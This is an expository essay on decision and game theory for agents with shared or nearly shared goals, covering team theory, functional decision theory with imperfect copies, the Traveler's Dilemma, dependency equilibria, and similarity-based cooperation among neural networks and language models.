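The second condition is the difficult one because bad policies can also pass the test. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving to the end, she should always drive on. But if her policy is always to exit, she knows she is at the first exit, and she expects that if she drove on, she would leave at the second and get 0. Exiting now gets her 1, so she exits. She has failed to coordinate with herself, and changing her choice at only one exit would not help.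 "All yea" is stable for the same reason.

### Teams that fall short of their best

Economists have studied groups like this since the 1950s in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in a 1972 book. The members of a team all want the same outcome but know different things, so each needs her own policy. Team theorists distinguish the best set of policies from one that is only "person-by-person optimal", their term for a Nash equilibrium. The charity's ten supporters can be in a Nash equilibrium at $550 as well as at $700.

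The team can also raise less money just because its members can't share what they know. If the deciders could talk, they would count themselves, then say yea after tails and nay after heads, and the charity would receive $850 on average. The best plan without talking raises $150 less.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, studied teams whose interchangeable members all follow the same strategy. They proved that if no small change to the shared strategy would help the team, then no single member can help it by changing her own strategy, however drastically. Suppose one member could help by switching to some act, and every member becomes more likely to choose that act by a small amount ε. The chance that exactly one member switches is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional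 to ε². If ε is small enough, the expected gain from one switch outweighs any expected harm from several, so a small change to the shared strategy would help the team. Emmons and colleagues note that their proof resembles Taylor's.

This makes a team stable but also harder to improve. Researchers often train cooperative programs by adjusting one set of parameters that all the programs share. Once small adjustments stop helping, retraining one program alone can't help either, so any further improvement requires changing at least two together. The charity's supporters would have the same problem at "all yea", since neither a small shared change nor a large individual one would increase the donation.

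Some of these shared strategies are also fragile. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, two identical self-driving taxis do best by serving different groups of passengers, so they face the rescuers' problem with the two valleys. The best shared strategy is again for each to toss a fair coin. But if one taxi starts to favour a group even slightly, the other does better by always serving the other group. Emmons and colleagues proved that, apart from certain special cases, a shared strategy of this kind is stable under small joint changes exactly when it involves no randomness. In games with random payoffs and two to five players, the best shared strategy they found was random, and so unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the game.

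### The cost of finding the best joint policy

One side of the 2018 exchange expected a theory of coordination for agents with a shared goal to be simple. The rule is short: before observing anything, the agents find the joint policy with the highest expected utility, and then they all follow it. If the game is already written out as a table of payoffs, applying the rule is easy, because a computer only has to find the largest entry. When the agents have different goals, the problem is difficult even with a table. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player table as PPAD-complete, which means computer scientists know no efficient method for it and doubt that one exists.

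But the table for a team can be enormous. Suppose two agents each receive one of two signals before each move, then choose between two acts. With three moves, an agent may have seen any of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of signals when it has to act, so it has 2¹⁴ possible policies, and the pair has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, joint policies. With five moves, the pair has 2¹²⁴, which is more than 10³⁷.

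Some methods are faster than checking every policy, but they can't remove the difficulty in general. When one agent can see the whole state of its environment, the time it needs to find the best policy grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. If it sees only part of the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists think that no polynomial-time method exists. For two or more agents with separate observations and a fixed number of moves, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete, which implies, without any unproved conjecture, that no polynomial-time method exists.

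A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as one set of probabilities about the current state. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, agents with private observations face a harder problem because they share no such summary. Each has to allow for everything the others might have seen. If they could make all their observations public, they could plan as one agent.

More limited communication may not help as much. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they considered. The two claims are compatible if messages are costly or incomplete, since the agents then have to plan what to tell one another as well as what to do. They also identified easier classes, including some goal-directed problems solvable in polynomial time. These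 results all concern the hardest cases in a class, which a particular team may never face.

The theory may still be simple even though the best joint policy is hard to compute. The rule for perfect play in chess is also simple, though hard to apply, and even a lone agent with partial information faces a problem that may be intractable. But the difficulty limits how much a shared goal helps agents with different programs. If Ana and Ben can't find the best joint policy, each has to approximate it, and their programs may settle on different approximations. A designer who controls both can compute one approximation and install it in each. Without a designer, each has to guess which approximation the other has reached, even though they want exactly the same thing.

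## An imperfect copy with slightly different goals

Unlike Ana and Ben, who share a goal but may reason differently, an imperfect copy of a person reasons almost exactly like the original but may want something slightly different. One side of the 2018 exchange used the example of a slightly imperfect simulation of a person to argue against the idea that decision theory stops applying when agents' goals differ.

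### What a copying error changes

A copying error need not change the copy's goals, although the objection assumes it will. Suppose an experimenter copies Mira for the twin prisoner's dilemma and makes one mistake in the copy, Nora. Nora might have a faulty circuit, so that one time in a hundred she does the opposite of what she decided. She might have a false belief, such as that mutual cooperation pays $900,000 each instead of $1,000,000. Or she might have a new goal. For example, she might want money for herself, as Mira does, but also value the enjoyment of defecting at $10.

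An outsider could find these errors hard to tell apart. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, and by that method a copy with a faulty circuit could seem to have a different utility function. But a Nora who defects because of the circuit still has the same goal and has failed to do what she decided to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only this loss of reliability. They write that if the predictor's model is imperfect, or the agent behaves partly at random, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". In their formal version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the output of the agent's function and on a separate variable for whether the predictor is right this time, which it is with probability 0.99. The predictor's model could be notes on scratch paper, so it needn't have goals.

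They treat a blackmail dilemma in the same way. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so the blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. A victim who always pays loses $1,000 every time. One who always refuses loses $1,000,000, but only when the blackmailer makes a mistake. If that happens 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. Above 0.1 per cent, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11.)

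### How much resemblance is enough

We can do a similar calculation for the twins. Let *r* be the probability that Nora computes the same function as Mira. If she doesn't, her choice has nothing to do with Mira's, and she cooperates with some probability *q*. Mira's options are then worth

$$\begin{aligned}\text{cooperate:}\quad & 1{,}000{,}000\,r + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r)\,q\\ \text{defect:}\quad & 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r)\,q\end{aligned}$$

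The last term is the same in both lines, so *q* doesn't affect which choice is better. Cooperating is better whenever *r* is above 0.001, so Mira should cooperate with a near-stranger if there is more than one chance in a thousand that the stranger is her twin.

Suppose she knows less than this, only that she and Nora choose alike with probability *m*, whichever act she takes. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × *m*, and defecting is worth $1,000 × *m* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *m*). Cooperating is better when *m* is above 0.5005. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better when the predictor's accuracy is above the same threshold, as one would expect if Lewis was right that the two problems have the same structure.

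One in a thousand and just over a half look like very different standards, but they agree if an independent player cooperates half the time. Such a player matches Mira half the time by luck. The total probability of a match is therefore

$$m = r + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

and when *r* is 0.001, *m* is 0.5005.

A single match rate can mislead Mira if independent players cooperate more or less than half the time. Suppose strangers cooperate 90 per cent of the time, whatever she does. If she cooperates, she matches them 90 per cent of the time, which is far above 0.5005, but she would do better to defect because their choices don't depend on hers. She needs to know both her match rate when she cooperates and her match rate when she defects. Cooperating is better if the two add up to more than 1.001, and in this model they always add up to 1 + *r*. With the strangers they are 0.9 and 0.1, so *r* is zero.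 But if Mira always cooperates, she never finds out how often she would match if she defected.

The threshold of one in a thousand is also low because so little is at stake in defecting, $1,000 against $1,000,000. Hofstadter's game, with its payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing, sets a higher standard. A player should cooperate only if

$$r > \frac{1+q}{3+q}$$

which is between a third and a half. Six of his twenty friends cooperated. If we take *q* to be 0.3, a player would have needed about a 39 per cent chance that the other player's reasoning was her own.

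Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for finding *r*. It is also odd to use *r* for a near-copy, because it is the probability that Nora is exactly like Mira rather than a complete stranger, and a Nora who enjoys defecting is neither. If she did the first calculation herself, she would cooperate whenever *r* was above 0.00101, so she and Mira would almost always reach the same answer. Whether Mira can rely on this depends on where in the theory we put Nora's goal.

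### Is the goal part of the function?

In the 2017 formula, the variable Mira sets is tied to her exact model of the world, including the utilities. Nora's extra $10 makes her model different from Mira's, so Nora's output is a different variable. Mira has to hold that variable fixed, so she defects. On this reading, a $10 difference has the same effect as replacing Nora with a stranger. So does a false belief, even one that doesn't affect what Nora wants.

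This is how Yudkowsky and Soares treated agents who like and dislike smoking in the smoking lesion problem. When an agent who likes smoking considers smoking, she doesn't change her estimate of what the other agent's function would return. This is harmless, because that estimate adds the same amount to the value of both her options. The two functions also ought to give different answers, since one agent likes smoking and the other doesn't. So the example illustrates the definition, but it gives little reason to think that every small difference in goals should break the link.

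Yudkowsky and Soares, however, informally describe a decision function as a set of rules that takes the goal as one of its inputs. Mira and Nora use the same rules, so if Mira supposes that the rules worked differently, she may have to suppose that Nora would act differently too.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks how far that supposition should spread. Suppose FDT gives one answer to Mira's problem and another to a different problem. If Mira can imagine a different answer to hers while keeping the other answer fixed, she may treat Nora's output as fixed too, and she is back to defecting. If she can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because a different act has advantages in another kind of problem. Avoiding both results would require specifying which inputs have answers that change together.

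Comparing whole policies avoids guessing, because a policy covers both inputs explicitly. It got the guard and the inmate to cooperate in their original game. Here a policy says what to do with Mira's goal and what to do with Nora's, and the four policies have these values, with Nora's $10 included:

| Policy | Value to Mira | Value to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
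| Only Mira cooperates | $0 | $1,001,010 |
| Only Nora cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both defect | $1,000 | $1,010 |

Mira most prefers the policy in which only Nora cooperates, and Nora most prefers the one in which only Mira cooperates. If each plays her own part in the policy she prefers, both defect. The guard and the inmate had a common utility function before the draw because each had an even chance of either role. Mira and Nora have no such common utility function because their goals were not assigned by a draw. They could still maximise a weighted average of their two utilities, but they would first have to agree on the weights.

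The exact twins' interests conflicted even without the $10, but they gave their function identical inputs, so the only policies were "both cooperate" and "both defect". Nora's $10 makes the inputs distinguishable, which adds the two policies where one cooperates and the other defects. The copies in Wei Dai's game needed a way to be distinguished in order to win, but Mira and Nora would be better off with identical inputs.

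They might try to ignore the difference by rounding every payoff to the nearest $1,000 before deciding. Nora's $10 would then disappear, and their inputs would match again if nothing else about them differed. But this works only if both round in the same way, and it fails if two slightly different payoffs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

### Two approximations of one theory

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Sylvester Kollin argues that even two agents trying to follow FDT will usually defect. No real agent can carry out the ideal theory, so each has to approximate it, perhaps by estimating expected utilities from random samples or by using rules of thumb to plan. Two agents are unlikely to use exactly the same approximations, so they will probably compute different functions even if their goals are the same.

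Kollin gives each approximation its own variable. Both depend on ideal FDT, because each agent is trying to do what the ideal theory recommends, but neither depends on the other. When Mira supposes that her approximation returns "cooperate", the "do" operation doesn't change ideal FDT, so it doesn't change Nora's approximation either. Mira therefore defects, and so does Nora.

They would do better with a version of the theory that uses conditional probability. Suppose Mira thinks that the ideal recommendation is equally likely to be "cooperate" or "defect", and that each approximation independently gets it right 90 per cent of the time. If she learns that her own approximation has returned "cooperate", the chance that Nora's has too is

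$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

By symmetry, the match rate is the same if hers returns "defect". That rate is well above 0.5005, so she cooperates. But if she already knew what ideal FDT recommended, she would learn nothing more about Nora's output from her own, and the argument would fail.

One objection is that the two agents might be using the same approximation. With these payoffs, Mira needs only slightly more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are. Kollin answers that the chance will be too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate the theory and the slightest difference breaks the link. That is plausible for programs that two people wrote separately, but much less so for two runs of one program on the same data, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

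Another reply is that the prisoner's dilemma is easy, and two agents could both follow ideal FDT in easy problems and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin objects that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place, because he treats a decision function as one table of situations and acts, so changing a single entry makes it a different function. This seems too strict, because the formula has Mira set only one output, not the whole table, and it is hard to see why a disagreement with Nora about an unrelated problem should matter. But each output depends on the agent's complete model of the world, and two realistic agents won't have identical models.

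Kollin also considers agents who use the ideal theory directly. Mira knows that Nora's approximation depends on ideal FDT, so she could imagine that she is ideal FDT and that her choice partly determines Nora's. If Nora does the same, each expects the other to cooperate, because the other imagines herself to be ideal FDT playing against itself. Each then sees a chance to exploit a cooperator, and both defect. Kollin isn't sure that anyone could make this kind of reasoning precise, so this part of his case is less secure than the rest.

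A commenter thought he took the rules for logical variables too seriously. People add these variables to a model because they help work out what follows from a decision, and agents who care about different things may reasonably draw them differently. If so, Mira could use one variable for two approximations that are close enough. She would then cooperate, but only because she had judged them close enough, and the theory gives her no test for that.

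Kollin doesn't think there is an objective way to score decision theories, and he recommends conditional probability only to people who want a theory that reliably leads to cooperation with similar opponents. Even then it may fail, because if two developers give their AI systems slightly different starting principles and the systems later improve themselves, the systems may not make closely correlated choices by the time they meet.

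### The simulation in the objection

Kollin argues that FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If she is just a good psychologist, he thinks FDT might recommend taking both boxes. But if she builds her model by approximating the agent, including the agent's departures from the ideal, her prediction depends on the agent's function and FDT recommends taking one box. Such an imperfect simulation is like a scribe with poor eyesight copying a calculator's display. The scribe makes mistakes, but what he writes still depends on what the calculator shows.

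This answers the case in the 2018 exchange. Your simulation of me depends on my function, so I should take it into account even if errors have given it a slightly different utility function. So the objection is right that a difference in utility functions doesn't make FDT irrelevant. But the simulation is part of a predictor's equipment and gets nothing from the outcome, so I don't need to coordinate with it. The proposal being criticized was about agents who each have something to gain.

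If the copy is a player, the dependence may run only one way. Suppose Mira and Nora both know that Nora is a flawed copy of Mira. Mira might reason that Nora's function depends on hers, and cooperate. But Mira's function doesn't depend on Nora's. If Nora supposes that her own function returns "cooperate", Mira's choice stays the same, so Nora defects. If Nora will defect whatever Mira decides, her choice doesn't depend on Mira's, and Mira has no reason to cooperate either. The objection suggests that a predictor needn't share the agent's goals, but it doesn't extend FDT to players with different goals.

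### Supposing something impossible

All these arguments depend on what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't return. Schwarz thinks we have no good models of such suppositions. When mathematicians assume something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, anything would follow from "FDT recommends two boxes", including both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains $1,000,000.

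Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. While imagining the impossible output, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function doesn't return that output. She would then be certain of some premises while rejecting what they entail, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have her suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". That would remove the contradiction, but a near-copy would still have to work out what this implied about the other player.

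The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) concentrates on near-copies. According to the post, nothing could settle, for example, whether changing my algorithm changes my brother's, or whether changing the algorithm of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 changes that of Claude Opus 4.7. A realistic predictor doesn't simulate anyone exactly either, so on this view FDT has no definite recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

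The natural repair is to use correlation, so that Mira asks what she would expect Nora to do if she learned her own output. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives a counterexample in which a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. Learning that your algorithm takes one box is then evidence that you lack the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, which FDT is not supposed to do. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because the predictor could use an algorithm to check for the gene. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that isn't just correlation between their outputs and that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as telling the same jokes.

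It may not even be clear when two algorithms are the same. The post quotes an example from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which a foreign calculator works like ours except that it shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It might be computing the negative of each answer, or the same answer in a country where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks that nothing about the physical machine determines which of these it is doing.

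Defenders of FDT have a good answer to the calculator example. Anyone who knows what one machine displays can work out what the other displays, whatever the minus sign means, and that is all a decision-maker needs. One defender extended the idea to twins. Suppose Mira sits in a red room and Nora in a blue one, and their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. Mira can take any sequence of steps that would lead her to cooperate, swap "red" and "blue" throughout, translate it into Nora's language, and get a sequence that would lead Nora to cooperate. The same is true of defecting. Mira can therefore prove that they will choose alike before she knows what either will choose.

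Nora's $10 is harder to handle because changing an amount can reverse a comparison and make a valid step invalid, which swapping two names can't do. If Mira cooperates because $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, the matching comparison for Nora is between $1,000,000 and $1,010, and $1,000,000 is still more. But Mira also has to consider what Nora would do if Mira defected. No valid sequence of steps leads Mira to defect, so she has no reasoning to translate into Nora's terms. She could assume that any error in her reasoning would also occur in Nora's, but she couldn't prove it.

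Some defenders reply that causal theories have the same weakness. A causal theorist may have to ask which possible world with one changed act is closest to ours, or what counts as an intervention, and the answers to both questions are disputed. The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers can test many causal claims by experiment, while nobody has described an experiment that would show how one function's output depends on another's.

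### Graphs and programs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, narrow down where FDT needs impossible suppositions. They give each variable in a causal graph a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it behaves. The mechanism of an agent's decision *D* is her decision rule, $\tilde{D}$. A CDT agent supposes that her decision changes and takes account of her observations, while an FDT agent supposes that her rule changes and doesn't:

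$$\text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d), \mathrm{Obs}] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$$

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who chose between rules would take one box, as FDT recommends. The predictor bases her prediction on the agent's rule, so changing the rule causes the prediction to change.

This doesn't work for twins. Their rules come from the same source code, but changing the rule in Mira's machine has no effect on the one in Nora's, so a causal theorist who chose between rules would still defect. Mira can include a change to Nora's rule only by supposing that the code would run differently everywhere, which is again a logical supposition. MacDermott and colleagues accept that we can't yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn what follows from such a supposition. They add in a footnote that one could draw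 the twins' policies as influencing each other, but they draw the graph from one agent's point of view.

As a substitute, they suggest a version of EDT that chooses between rules without updating on observations:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde{D}=\tilde{d}]$$

Mira would then ask how well agents with a given rule tend to do. She could apply this approach to a near-copy with a different goal, because it requires only a correlation. Kollin prefers a similar theory for the same reason. The objection about the gene applies to Mira's approach, but MacDermott and colleagues think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers already doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

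Another way to avoid impossible suppositions is to treat the whole decision problem as a program. Let Env be a program that takes a policy as its input, plays out the problem and returns the agent's utility. FDT then becomes a search for the policy with the highest result:

$$\text{Policy}^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\text{Policy}}\ \text{Env}(\text{Policy})$$

For exact twins, Env runs the policy twice, once for each twin. "Always cooperate" returns $1,000,000 and "always defect" returns $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, Env runs the policy once to make the prediction and again to make the choice. Mira compares the actual outputs of different programs, so she never has to imagine a function returning the wrong output. This resembles the variant of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. Their objection doesn't apply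 here because Env also puts the new policy inside the predictor.

The difficulty is now in writing Env, because the programmer has to decide where the policy appears. The choice is obvious for an exact copy. If Nora enjoys defecting, the programmer could run Mira's policy in her place, and the search would return "cooperate". The programmer could also give Nora a fixed policy of her own, and the search would return "defect". Running Mira's policy with probability *r* leaves the original question, what *r* is, unanswered.

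A more faithful version would have Nora run her own search, using an Env with her own utilities. But her Env has to include Mira, who is searching too, so neither search can finish until the other has. They could stop the regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are each best given the other, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

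## Separate agents whose goals almost agree

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which two agents with nearly the same goal end up with the lowest quality available. Their programs are unrelated, unlike Nora's and Mira's, which were nearly the same. Ana and Ben could aim for the best outcome without reading each other's code because they had exactly the same goal.

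Ana and Ben each provide half of a service and choose a quality for their half, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker half, so the joint quality *q* is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's utility is *q*, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number. If they choose the same number, each gets half the bonus. Here are some of the payoffs, with Ana's first:

| | Ben 7 | Ben 6 | Ben 5 | Ben 0 |
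|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana 7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana 6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana 5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana 0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both choose 7, each gets 9. But Ben can get 10 by dropping to 6, which leaves Ana with 6. Her best reply to 6 is 5, his best reply to 5 is 4, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each. Both choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither can gain by raising their quality alone, because they would lose their half of the bonus without improving the service.

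Ana can reach this result without expecting any particular number from Ben, because 7 is never her best choice. If Ben might choose 7 or 6, she does better with 6 than with 7. If she is sure he will go lower, she does better by choosing one less than the highest number he might choose, or 0 if he is certain to choose 0. Ben can rule out 7 in the same way. With 7 ruled out, the same argument rules out 6, then 5, and so on until only 0 is left.

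The two agents' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and neither is more than 4 away from *q*. Yet the joint quality falls from 7 to 0. Two exact copies following FDT would compare only the outcomes in which they make the same choice, and choose 7. The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu published in 1994. Conitzer and Oesterheld use it to warn that a group of AI systems can produce a terrible result even if each system's goal is almost exactly what people want.

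### How small a difference is harmless

A bonus of 4 can change Ana's choice even though the top payoff is 10, because she isn't choosing between the best outcome and the worst. When she drops from 7 to 6, she lowers *q* by only 1 and gains an extra 2 from the bonus. A difference in goals is harmless if it is small compared with the loss from a single agent's change.

To make this exact, let *u* be a common utility function and let *s*\* be the profile with the highest *u*. Suppose that any change by one agent alone lowers *u* by at least *d*, and that each agent's own utility is always within *e* of *u*. If Ana changes alone and the new profile is *s*′, then

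$$u_{\text{Ana}}(s') \;\le\; u(s') + e \;\le\; u(s^*) - d + e \;\le\; u_{\text{Ana}}(s^*) - d + 2e$$

Ana therefore loses by changing whenever 2*e* is less than *d*, and *s*\* remains an equilibrium. The difference is doubled because she might value *s*\* at *e* less than the common utility and *s*′ at *e* more. The earlier argument about common-payoff games is the case in which *e* is zero.

Now let the bonus be *B* instead of 4. Matching at 7 is worth 7 + *B*/2 to each agent, and undercutting by one is worth 6 + *B*. The match therefore survives exactly while *B* is at most 2. The general condition gives the same limit if we apply it only where it matters, to outcomes that an agent can reach from the match by changing alone. There she gets either half the bonus or all of it, so her utility is always within *B*/4 of a common utility of *q* + 3*B*/4. Since *d* is 1, the condition is that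 *B*/2 is less than 1. (When *B* is exactly 2, she gains nothing by undercutting but loses nothing either.)

No difference between the agents' goals is small enough to be harmless in every game. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that making the scale of qualities finer can bring the goals as close to perfect agreement as we like. For example, if Ana and Ben choose in steps of 0.01, *d* shrinks to 0.01, so a bonus of 0.04 is enough to move their choices from 7 to 0.

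Even below the limit, the agents may not reach the best outcome. With any bonus between 0 and 2, matching at any number, including 3, is an equilibrium, since an agent who raises her quality alone gives up half the bonus. Suppose Ana thinks that Ben will choose 7 with probability *p* and otherwise 6. Choosing 7 is better for her than choosing 6 only if *p* is above *B*/2. With a bonus of 0.2, *p* must be above 10 per cent, but with a bonus of 1.8 it must be above 90 per cent.

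One side of the 2018 exchange held that problems involving agents with different utility functions belong to game theory. That seems too strict when the bonus is 0.2, because Ana and Ben then face nearly the same problem as if they shared a goal. But when the bonus is 4, their goals alone can't sustain the match at 7, and they need some other connection between their choices.

### Correlated choices

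The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed an equilibrium in which the players' choices can be correlated. In a Nash equilibrium, Ana holds Ben's probabilities fixed while she compares her options. In a dependency equilibrium, she uses the probabilities that each of her options would give her as evidence about him. Let *p* be a joint probability distribution over pairs of choices, with *x* for Ana's choice and *y* for Ben's. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every *x* that Ana chooses with positive probability and every alternative *x*′,

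$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,u_{\text{Ana}}(x,y) \;\ge\; \sum_y p(y \mid x')\,u_{\text{Ana}}(x',y)$$

and the same holds for Ben. Both players are making EDT's calculation, and a single distribution has to satisfy them both.

Spohn applied this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. If Ana cooperates, there is a 3/4 chance that Ben does too, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to her. If she defects, there is a 1/4 chance that he cooperates, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The same is true for Ben, so neither has a reason to prefer one action over the other, and this is a dependency equilibrium. Certain mutual cooperation is also a dependency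 equilibrium, and no other is better for either player.

If Ana is certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on her defecting are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares raised this problem for EDT. Spohn handles it by using distributions that give every pair of choices a small positive probability, then letting the extra probabilities shrink towards zero.

The same method shows that both players choosing 7 is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben almost always choose 7, but when one of them chooses something else, the other almost always chooses 0. Choosing 7 is then worth nearly 9 to Ana, while choosing 6 is worth close to nothing. Spohn proved more generally that any pair of choices is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium.

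Unfortunately, far too many outcomes are dependency equilibria. In the quality game, 38 of the 64 pairs of choices give both agents at least 2, which is what each gets when both choose 0. All 38 are dependency equilibria, including the one in which Ana chooses 7 and Ben chooses 2, which gives her 2 and him 6. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes the same problem geometrically. In a typical game, the Nash equilibria are isolated points, while the dependency equilibria form a set with many dimensions.

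In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, an older concept, a mediator draws a pair of choices at random and tells each player only her own part, and neither can gain by disobeying. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that prisoners still defect under this concept, because a player who considers disobeying ignores what her disobedience would suggest about the other player. It adopts Spohn's dependency equilibrium instead and extends it to players with private information. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fits dependency equilibria into a theory of agents that learn to predict themselves along with their surroundings, and proves that every dependency equilibrium is a special case of a broader equilibrium for such agents.

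### Policies that can see how alike they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) supplies a mechanism for the correlation, which Spohn's definition leaves unexplained. Two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play a game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. This number reveals much less than the policies' full source code would.

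Their simplest example uses a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both principals set the threshold at 1, the gap is zero and neither number can exceed 1, so both policies always cooperate.

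Suppose Ana tries to exploit this by lowering her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates 80 per cent of the time. Ben's policy also depends on the gap, and it now cooperates only 90 per cent of the time. Ana gains 0.2 on average by defecting more often and loses 0.3 because Ben's policy defects more often. Her payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, so she does better to leave the threshold at 1.

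Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, principals can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold her. A measure that takes only the values 0 and 1 is enough. In the quality game the minimax payoff is 2, since Ana can always get 2 by choosing 0. The principals could therefore submit policies that choose 7 when the measure is 0 and choose 0 when it is 1. If Ana submitted a different policy and the measure was 1 as a result, Ben's policy would choose 0 and she would get at most 2.

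But the theorem also allows all 38 pairs that Spohn's concept allows, each with its own measure. A second theorem narrows the possibilities for measures that behave as we would expect, for instance by never rating two different policies as more alike than two copies of the same policy. With such measures, in certain symmetric games, if an equilibrium can't be improved for one principal without harming the other, it must give both the same payoff. This theorem applies only if Ana's choice has the same effect on the payoffs whatever Ben does. The quality game doesn't meet this condition, because moving from 6 to 7 lowers Ana's payoff by 1 if Ben chooses 7 and by 2 if he chooses 6.

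Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are both hard to learn. Each player gets −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, the two generally ended up defecting against each other, with an average payoff of −5.26.

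In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was low and defect when it was high. The networks were close to full cooperation after this stage, but lost some of it as they adjusted to each other. Twenty-six runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Networks can therefore learn this kind of cooperation, but only with help.

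### Similarity scores for language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) give the agents themselves a similarity score and ask how they would use it. In their model, an agent who considers changing her strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability *c* and will otherwise keep its current strategy. Setting *c* to 0 gives a Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the case of exact copies.

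Their analysis covers the Traveler's Dilemma with any number of options, and with eight it has the same payoffs as the quality game. Suppose both agents choose 7 and Ana considers 6. She gets 8 if Ben follows her down and 10 if he doesn't, so she expects 10 − 2*c*. This is no better than 9 when *c* is at least one half. For a bonus of *B* greater than 2, the requirement becomes

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{2}{B}$$

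So the further apart the agents' goals are, the more alike their decisions must be. When *c* is at most 2/9, two agents who both choose 0 have no reason to switch to 7. No equilibrium of this kind exists when *c* is between 2/9 and one half, and when *c* is above 2/3, the only one is for both agents to choose 7.

Kundu and colleagues then gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma with Spohn's payoffs, for which their model predicts cooperation above 50 per cent similarity. They told each language model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked for a decision ten times at each level. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. The researchers then retested five of the language models with higher rewards for mutual cooperation, which lowered the predicted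 threshold to 20 or 10 per cent. As predicted, the four that had responded to similarity in the first test all cooperated more than before at lower levels of similarity.

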